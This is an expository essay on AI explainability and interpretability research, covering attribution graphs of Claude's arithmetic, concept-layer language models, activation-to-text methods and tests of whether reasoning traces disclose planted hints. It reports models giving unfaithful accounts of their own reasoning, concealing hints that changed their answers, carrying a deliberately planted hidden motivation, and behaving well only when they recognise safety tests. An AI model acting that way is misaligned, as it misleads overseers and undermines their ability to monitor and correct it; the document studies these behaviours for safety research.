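Some philosophers think whether a model works matters far more than whether anyone can explain it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their arguments before criticising them. London points out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and asks why AI should meet a higher standard. If doctors prefer a readable model to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that people are justified in believing an AI system's results when a reliable process produces them. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining the model.

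The asthma rule would have passed an accuracy test. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so most asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care, and the low-risk predictions for them were mostly right. Correcting the rule would probably have lowered the model's test score. In a 2017 talk, Caruana described a model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95. He said it was not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

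This reply works better against London than against Durán and Jongsma, who count expert knowledge as part of reliability. Buijsman explains that, on their view, a system that infers criminality from faces is unreliable however well it does on a test, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. An expert could also have tested the pneumonia networks by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the two scores, but would first have had to think of asthma. The researchers of the 1990s suspected the networks only because a readable model contained the asthma rule.

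Someone who cares only about outcomes could argue, seemingly correctly, that the model should be judged by whether patients do better when hospitals follow it, not by how well it predicts deaths in old records. A clinical trial can measure that, but a trial of the uncorrected model might have exposed the asthma error through the deaths of patients whom the hospital had sent home. Reading the model first is a way to find the error without putting patients at risk.

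Buijsman argues that explainability is worth having even if only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings a human usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system improves outcomes only if people rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort. A doctor might likewise have overruled a low risk score for an asthmatic patient, or might have stopped checking the scores.

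These experiments are good evidence that a model's accuracy does not determine the quality of the decisions. They are weaker evidence that explanations help, since Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fail to get people to rely on a system to the right degree. The proposal is therefore only that people may use opaque systems to support high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

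Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check an opaque model's predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, without making claims about what happens inside it. They would stop trying to explain such models to users, but they exempt models designed to be interpretable from their criticism. In the pneumonia case, the recorded outcomes would have confirmed the low scores for asthmatics, while medical knowledge would have contradicted them if the experts had looked at asthmatics as a group.

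*Justifiability and AI* (2026) likewise concludes that people can trust a model they cannot explain, as long as it is justifiable. This requires good reasons for the model's outputs, but not knowledge of what produced them. The asthma rule fails this standard because there is no good reason to send an asthmatic patient home, but again someone has to notice the rule first.

### An additive layer inside a language model

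A language model has no short list of meaningful features to draw curves for. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published an attempt to build a partly readable one anyway. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion learned parameters. Like other language models, it gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score and uses the scores to choose what to write. The difference is that the scores have to pass through a layer of concepts:

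*score of a word = sum of the contributions of all active concepts + remainder*

This has the same form as the pneumonia model, with concepts instead of symptoms. Madsen and colleagues had another language model tag 44 million passages of text. They then grouped the tags into about 33,700 named concepts and used these to label the whole training corpus.

They consider an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If a concept contributes two points to a word's score, removing that contribution should lower the score by two points. This holds exactly in Steerling's concept layer, because the layer only adds contributions together. *Validity* means that the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. Deleting a word from the input of an ordinary language model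 can fail this condition, because the training data had no blanks and the output may change only because the input is unusual. The credit applicant with half a missed payment raised the same problem. Steerling was trained to fill in masked words, so its training did cover blanks. The pneumonia model also satisfies agreement exactly, but changing a patient's heart rate to 80 would violate validity, because no patient in the training data had a recorded rate near that.

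Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the 57.8% mean of six open models of similar size, whose averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of five comparable models. All the comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training as Steerling, so the gap could be due to the concept layer, the shorter training or both.

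For a cleaner comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and no penalty that grows with size. This is encouraging, but these models were much smaller than Steerling.

Much of Steerling remains unreadable, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The concept layer comes at the end, after a large conventional network has determined which concepts are active, so a user can find out that a concept favoured a certain word but not why the concept was active. Concepts account for about 88% of the scores, but this includes unnamed concepts, which the model developed without labels and which outnumber the named ones three to one. The remainder accounts for the other 12%.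 They tried removing the remainder in smaller models, but performance fell so much that they kept it.

The names could also be misleading. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The attribution would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would not know that gender had played a part. To check the names, they gave lists of words typical of 100 concepts to nine people, who found a clearly recognisable idea in 55% of their responses. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts, giving the automatically generated names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names fit the texts they came from. To test whether the names also fit what the trained model uses the concepts for, Madsen and colleagues had another language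 model compare the names of a sample of concepts with the words that each concept most strongly promotes. It rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

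## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Steerling's developers built its concept layer so that people can read it, but the network beneath is as opaque as any other language model's. Lindsey and colleagues tried to explain the network of an ordinary language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the simplest computations they traced was the sum 36 + 59, and they also asked the model how it had got the answer.

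### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add during training rather than being programmed to do it. The researchers found that its method splits the problem in two. One group of features estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which promotes a feature for sums near 92. Another group handles only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes a feature for sums ending in 5.

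Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither result is enough alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 105.

The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responds to, and plotted the feature's activity on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 should appear as a diagonal stripe, and the feature for last digits 6 and 9 as a repeating pattern of 200 points. Labels for arithmetic are easier to check than a label such as "pre-eclampsia", because researchers can test every sum in this range but can't test every way of describing an illness.

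The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it was also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a list of references. For an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one that responds to two last digits of 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. This is strong evidence for the last-digit route, because changing a mislabelled feature might also have changed the year, but probably not to the one the label implied.

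### The explanation Claude gave

In another conversation, a user asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens to get 9. Children learn this method at school, and it gives 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as when the prompt contained only the sum, none of which performs the carrying step.

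The explanation is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the rest is wrong. In the traced computation, the model never adds 3 and 5, and it doesn't need to carry anything because its estimate of the sum's size already accounts for the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying the one. Training also adjusted its internal computation until its answers were correct, but nothing required the explanation to match that computation.

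This is probably the clearest measured gap between a rationale and a mechanism. Both accounts of the sum are procedures with the same inputs and result, so one can compare them step by step and see where they differ. The note on pre-eclampsia, by contrast, was mainly incomplete, and a brief medical rationale is hard to compare with a diagram of features. The model's answer to the sum is also correct, so checking the arithmetic would not show even a mathematician that the explanation is unfaithful.

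This example covers only one sum in one small model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are false. Finding the two routes is good evidence that they exist, but the failure to find a carrying step is weaker evidence that there is none, because the method leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### How to make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons then processes it at each word. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active ones explains very little.

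The researchers therefore work with features, which they train to reproduce the neurons' output. Training also penalises features for being active too much, because a feature that is seldom active is more likely to stand for one thing, which makes it easier to interpret. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The researchers replace the neurons with the features to get a *replacement model*. It only approximates the original, so for a given prompt they add corrections, called error nodes, that make up the difference at every point. They also copy the original model's attention pattern and hold it fixed. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

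With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

*influence of feature A on feature B = (activity of A) × (weight of the connection from A to B)*

The total input to B is the sum of all such influences. The pneumonia model also adds its inputs, but here the inputs are themselves sums of earlier inputs, over many layers. An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows features as points and influences as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the output.

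A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group related features by hand and name the groups. This last step produces the simple diagram of two routes to 95, and Lindsey and colleagues call such simplifications subjective.

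This account describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers intervene on the original model, as they did with the pre-eclampsia features, and check whether the effects match the graph. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust the explanation to fit the results. Some effects in the earlier layers have to match the graph, because the technique holds activity there at chosen values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as 1998 instead of 1995.

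### What the graph leaves out

Without the corrections, the best replacement model predicted the same next word as the original in only half of the cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small 18-layer model, not on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used fairly hard cases, in which the original predicted the right word but gave it a probability below 80%, so the match on ordinary text may well be better. In the other half of the cases, the features alone would have led to a different word, so a graph for such a prompt ends in the right output only because of the error nodes.

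An error node is like a balancing entry in a company's accounts, which makes the totals agree without showing where the money went. Researchers can't interpret an error node, and no arrows lead into it, so they can't trace back any further when they reach one.

Holding the attention fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", where the prompt already supplied the N. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that its real influence was on the attention. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case when the model gave the opposite of "small" in French. A crucial interaction seemed to run through attention, where their method could not detect it.

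Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They call these examples a biased sample and add that even a successful case captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A case counts as successful if the researchers learned something worthwhile from it, even if the explanation is far from complete.

A complete explanation leaves out nothing that made a difference to the answer. Nobody can establish that an explanation is complete while part of the computation is unexplained. The size of that part is only a rough guide to its importance, because a small contribution can decide a close case, such as a loan application one point below the threshold. For 36 + 59, the evidence supports the claim that the two routes contribute to the answer, but it doesn't rule out a third, such as a memory of this particular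 sum. A stricter test would scramble everything outside the two routes and check whether the model still answers 95.

### A small network that only adds

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, came much closer to a complete explanation of addition by studying a far simpler network. It is the same general type of network as Claude, but it has two layers and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, and they trained it only to add two five-digit numbers. They call a network "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and the parts that carry it out, have identified and tested every kind of unusual case, and find that it makes at most one error in a million answers.

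The network writes its answer from left to right, which makes carrying difficult. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the very first digit depends on a carry that starts at the far right. Quirke and colleagues found that the network solves this by sorting each pair of digits into one of three classes before it writes anything:

| The two digits add up to | Carry to the left? |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | No |
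| Exactly 9 | Only if a carry arrives from the right |
| 10 or more | Yes |

It then combines these classes. In 44444 + 55556, the last pair makes 10 and all the others make 9, so the carry passes through every position and the answer starts with a 1. In 36 + 59, the ones make 15, which sends a carry to the tens. The tens make 8, or 9 with the carry, so there is no further carry.

So this small network does carry the one. Claude's explanation would be a roughly faithful account of how the network adds, though it is an unfaithful account of how Claude does. A reader who had only the explanation could not tell which of the two had produced the answer.

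To check their account, Quirke and colleagues replaced the output of one part of the network at a time with its average and recorded which answers went wrong. Each part was one attention unit or one block of neurons at one position in the text. The network relied on 36 of these parts. Two earlier hypotheses about the algorithm failed such tests, but the third passed. Seven networks that the researchers trained on numbers of five, six or ten digits all used the same algorithm.

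The accuracy figure is not enough without this account of the algorithm. There are ten billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, so a network that is right 99.9999% of the time could still get 10,000 of them wrong, and those errors might all be of one kind. An earlier network with a single layer was about 99% accurate but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through many digits. A carry passes through all five positions in only about one random sum in 22,000, so random tests would rarely include such cases. Researchers who know the algorithm can pick out the difficult sums and test them directly.

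"Fully explained" has a fairly clear meaning for this network because arithmetic defines the right answer and every unusual case. The researchers assigned the network's working parts roles in an algorithm that covers all these cases. But "verified" here means that experiments support the account without proving it. Quirke and colleagues only "posit" that the blocks of neurons combine the three classes in the way described.

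Very little of this carries over to a large model. Nobody can list every kind of unusual case for a system that answers questions about law, medicine and French vocabulary, because no theory defines the right answer to all those questions. The parts of a large model are also used for many things. A complete explanation of Claude's feature for 6 and 9 would have to cover its role in dating journal articles and everywhere else it is active.

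The difficulty already appears in much smaller networks. Quirke and colleagues inserted their addition network into a somewhat larger one and trained it to subtract as well. In one example, the combined network used 96 parts, 48 of them from the addition network, and most of the inserted parts ended up doing both addition and subtraction. When they tried to keep the inserted parts unchanged during training, accuracy fell. They report progress towards a known-good combined network but do not claim to have achieved one.

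### Do researchers claim more than they have shown?

Other researchers have described addition in large models differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers on circles. The model also uses this module to work out that six months after August is February. These descriptions need not contradict the two routes in Claude, because the models differ and a helix could encode both the size of a number, by the distance along it, and its last digit, by the position around it.

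The helix study calls its result a "representation-level explanation". In a summary for a wider audience, the research institute IAIFI called it "a complete explanation" of how a language model performs a mathematical task. These are different claims, because an account of how a model represents numbers can be correct without covering everything the model does with them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how common such overstatement is in research papers. They sort evidence and claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which is whether two things occur together. The middle rung is intervention, which is whether changing one thing changes the other. The top rung is the counterfactual, which is whether the output for a particular input would have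 changed if one thing had been different. A claim is overstated when its wording belongs on a higher rung than its evidence.

The change from 1995 to 1998 is middle-rung evidence. But under the study's rules, "Claude uses two routes to add" is a top-rung claim, because it sounds as if these routes are the actual and only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention can show that a part is sufficient to shift the output without showing that it is necessary or that no other part could do the same.

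One study examined 186 claims from 50 papers, published between 2021 and 2026, on the inner workings of AI models. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, usually by one level. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 63%. The share was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

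The raters were language models, not human experts. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of ratings under human supervision, and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| What the seven models rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
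|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 0.66 | 70% |
| Strength of the wording | 0.56 | 34% |
| Gap between the two | 0.56 | 41% |

Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that the ratings of evidence and wording should both exceed 0.6, but the ratings of wording did not. The headline figure also depends heavily on the rater. The strictest model, Mistral Large, found overstatement in 66% of claims, and the most lenient, DeepSeek V3, found it in 34%. Claude Opus 4.5 found it in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in its supervised ratings. All these models learned from similar texts, including papers in this field, so the researchers treat agreement among the models as a check on consistency, not as proof that the ratings are right.

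The result also depends heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. The raters' instructions put "encodes" on the top rung, but the same paper's checklist for authors puts it on the lowest. Reclassifying the claims that overreached only through such conventional wording lowers the share to 47%. The raters also gave no credit for hedging, so they treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the study as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. It can't support that conclusion because it compares papers' wording with their methods and doesn't test whether any finding is true. It is better evidence that the verbs in these papers don't reliably indicate what the researchers did. Someone who reads that a model "computes" or "represents" something should look for the intervention behind the claim.

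### Turning internal activity into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes training and hours of work. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. That state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. The researchers solve this with a round trip between copies of the model:

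1. They take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A second copy of the model turns this activation into a text.
3. A third copy, which has only the text, tries to reconstruct the activation.

Training gives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Texts that contain more information about the activation should therefore score better, and the researchers found that the texts did become more informative during training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the text included the word "rabbit" before the model had written it.

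But nothing in the training explicitly rewards truth, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A false sentence gets the same reward as a true one if it helps the third copy reconstruct the numbers. The method does sometimes produce false sentences, including one that said the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, notes that such errors are easy to catch by comparing the text with the prompt, but that false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. The announcement gives no overall error rate. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting individual statements, and try to confirm what they find with independent methods.

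One check used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd behaviours such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI agents had to identify the motivation without access to the data used to implant it. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motivation themselves. The agents succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method, but this was a large improvement on the fewer than 3% in which they succeeded without it, even when they had other tools for inspecting the model.

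Anthropic also used the method to check whether its models suspect that they are being tested. In a coding test that gave Claude the chance to do damage, the descriptions contained signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned any. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations, so it is unlikely that the method is producing these signs at random. But test prompts may look artificial, and a copy of the model that writes about the activations they produce could mention this even if it had no effect on what Claude did.

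These texts have the same problem, since they describe what an activation contains at one moment, not how the model used it. If one mentioned carrying a 1 during the sum, researchers would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether carrying contributed to the answer.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a related approach called *activation oracles*, in which researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations. This lets a user ask about something specific instead of waiting for a description to mention it. But Claude also gave fluent answers to direct questions about 36 + 59, and access to the activations does not guarantee that an answer is true. Until someone has tested an oracle's answer, it is best treated as another post-hoc rationale, though one produced with better access to the evidence.

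### Is a full account of a large model attainable?

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the field's ambitious hope of reading a neural network the way programmers read a computer program. Such a reading would hold for every input, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. They identify an obstacle that would remain even with a perfect set of features. The features all have to communicate through a channel too narrow to keep them apart, so some connections that look important may be useless by-products of the crowding, or even harm the model's performance. To study these connections in detail, they used a network with only one layer.

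The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has largely given up the ambitious aim of near-complete reverse engineering. In its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that this goal still felt "far out of reach" and that progress towards it, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Replacing neurons with features leaves a persistent error. When researchers suppress one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single output can depend on a very large number of steps.

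The team now chooses practical problems with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and they understood very little else about how the model worked.

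Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical problem is informative only if it carries over to other situations. A method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning. The objection is fair, but it supports finding out why a particular method works, which is a much smaller task than explaining the whole model. The DeepMind team considers ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several. It doesn't call the larger task impossible, but it thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

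Others have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers mistakenly gave up on reading neurons directly. Much of the case for treating networks as too tangled to read came from an early image classifier, in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames this on flaws in that network's design and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that he can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

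If this is right, researchers may not need a replacement model, and without one there would be no error nodes. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and readable parts are only a start, because a full account would also have to include how they work together. Experts can miss things even in a model as small and readable as the one for pneumonia, and a large language model has far more neurons.

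Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, although Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

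Both laboratories changed direction because they judged other work more useful, which is weaker evidence than showing that a full account is impossible. Still, two of the teams best placed to produce such an account are no longer mainly trying to. Part of Lindsey's reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who rely on the written reasoning may miss more of what produced the answer.

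## Hints left unmentioned: whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer can't inspect its activations, but they can often read its reasoning trace. The model writes this trace before it answers, unlike Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which came afterward. To test whether models mention what influenced their answers, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it in the trace.

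### How the hint test works

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added suggestive material to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. They found that this material changed models' answers without appearing in their traces. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

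Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer has changed to that option, the researcher assumes that the hint influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

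Young used 498 questions and five kinds of written hint to collect 10,276 cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option. Two automatic judges assessed the reasoning traces. One, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other counted any trace containing a telltale word such as "professor" as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

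| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
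| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The judges' verdicts differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Presumably many traces mention the opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer. Such a trace discloses the hint but misrepresents its importance, and whether it counts as faithful depends on the judge's instructions. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and first with the other judge.

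The disclosure rates that Claude Sonnet 4 assigned as judge ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed since the earlier study. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hint and the judge's criterion.

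The hints were wrong, which may also matter. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and that conflict can appear in the trace. Many real influences, such as a colleague's correct guess at a diagnosis, cause no such conflict.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%.

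### Hints that take work to use

The most recent figures come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are recent but no longer the newest. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so it had little need for a hint.

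A model sometimes picks the hinted option by chance, and Young's method would count that as an undisclosed influence. Dhoot and colleagues correct for this:

*undisclosed influence = (share of questions on which the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint) − (share on which it gives that answer when there is no hint)*

When a simple hint stated the wrong answer in a block of data above the question, the result was positive for all eleven models, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often weren't the ones that concealed them most. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily swayed but only average at concealment, and GPT-5.5, which concealed the most, was moderately easy to sway.

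The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too high. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside researchers normally see summaries. A summary could omit a hint that the original trace mentioned. The two models with the lowest scores are open-weight, and their full traces are available.

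The study mainly examines hints that a model has to work out. One such hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where 0 stands for option A, 1 for B and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model that can't do such a calculation internally has to write it down, where a reader can see it. They had tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

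The new results mostly support them. Undisclosed influence fell to almost nothing for most of the eleven models. It was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and highest, at 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which got a different kind of calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hints fairly often but almost always showed the calculation.

The experiment can't show whether the other models ignored these hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them. The second explanation seems more likely, because nearly all the models decoded the hints when Dhoot and colleagues asked them to and let them write out their reasoning.

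They also measured how much each model needed the trace by comparing its decoding accuracy with and without one. The difference varied by model and task. For a hint such as (4657 × 3286) mod 4, a trace improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by about 50 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder, and some models may have learned this shortcut.

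Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually wrote out the calculation. The share of hints followed without a visible calculation did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and kind of hint. This helps anyone who reads traces today, but models acquired the behavior in training, and different training could remove it.

### Influences that nobody planted

The hint test covers only the cues that researchers insert. The written reasoning of a bank's language model might mention every inserted hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key, yet never mention that an applicant's address affected a refusal. The bank would have to suspect the address before it could test for it, just as the hospital had to think of asthma.

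Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the models were simply biased towards "yes" or "no". The rate of these contradictory answers was as high as 13% for one model in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

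The rates for those two models are far lower than their rates of unmentioned hints, but the two tests have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while this test counts all pairs of questions. This test also misses any bias that doesn't lead to a contradiction, so a model that leans towards yes and happens to be right would pass.

The hint test misses hints that influence a model without changing its answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told small open models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor. If the factor is four, an answer with a 50% chance rises to 80%, and one with a 5% chance rises to about 17%. The hint's influence is equally strong in both cases,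 but in the second the model's answer will usually stay the same, and the test will then discard the case.

The hints still influenced answers when the prompt warned that the source was unreliable. Some models openly disclosed this influence in their traces, including one that wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." A trace can evidently be faithful even when its reasoning is bad.

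*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises the further objection that tests of this kind depend on fooling the model. As models improve, they will fall for fewer hints, leaving researchers fewer cases to examine. That had not happened by October 2026, when all eleven models in the study by Dhoot and colleagues still followed simple hints more often than chance would predict.

### Which steps made a difference?

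A trace can also mislead when most of it had no effect on the answer. Researchers can test for this by editing the trace and letting the model continue from there. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes how Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting off the end of a trace or inserting a mistake. Accuracy dropped sharply on hard questions but hardly changed on easy ones, even when they removed the entire trace.

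Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of each step without editing anything. They borrow the idea of *advantage* from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards:

*advantage of a step = (expected outcome after the step) − (expected outcome before it)*

The outcome is 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as in the original trace and 0 otherwise, so the expected outcome is the probability of that answer. Du and colleagues estimate it by resampling. They cut the trace off just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times and count how often it reaches the original answer. Then they repeat the process with the trace cut off just after the step.

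In one trace, a model worked on a geometry problem for hundreds of steps. It wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. Much later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look similar, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged (an advantage of 0), while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% (an advantage of 0.42) because it uncovered a sign error in the position of one point.

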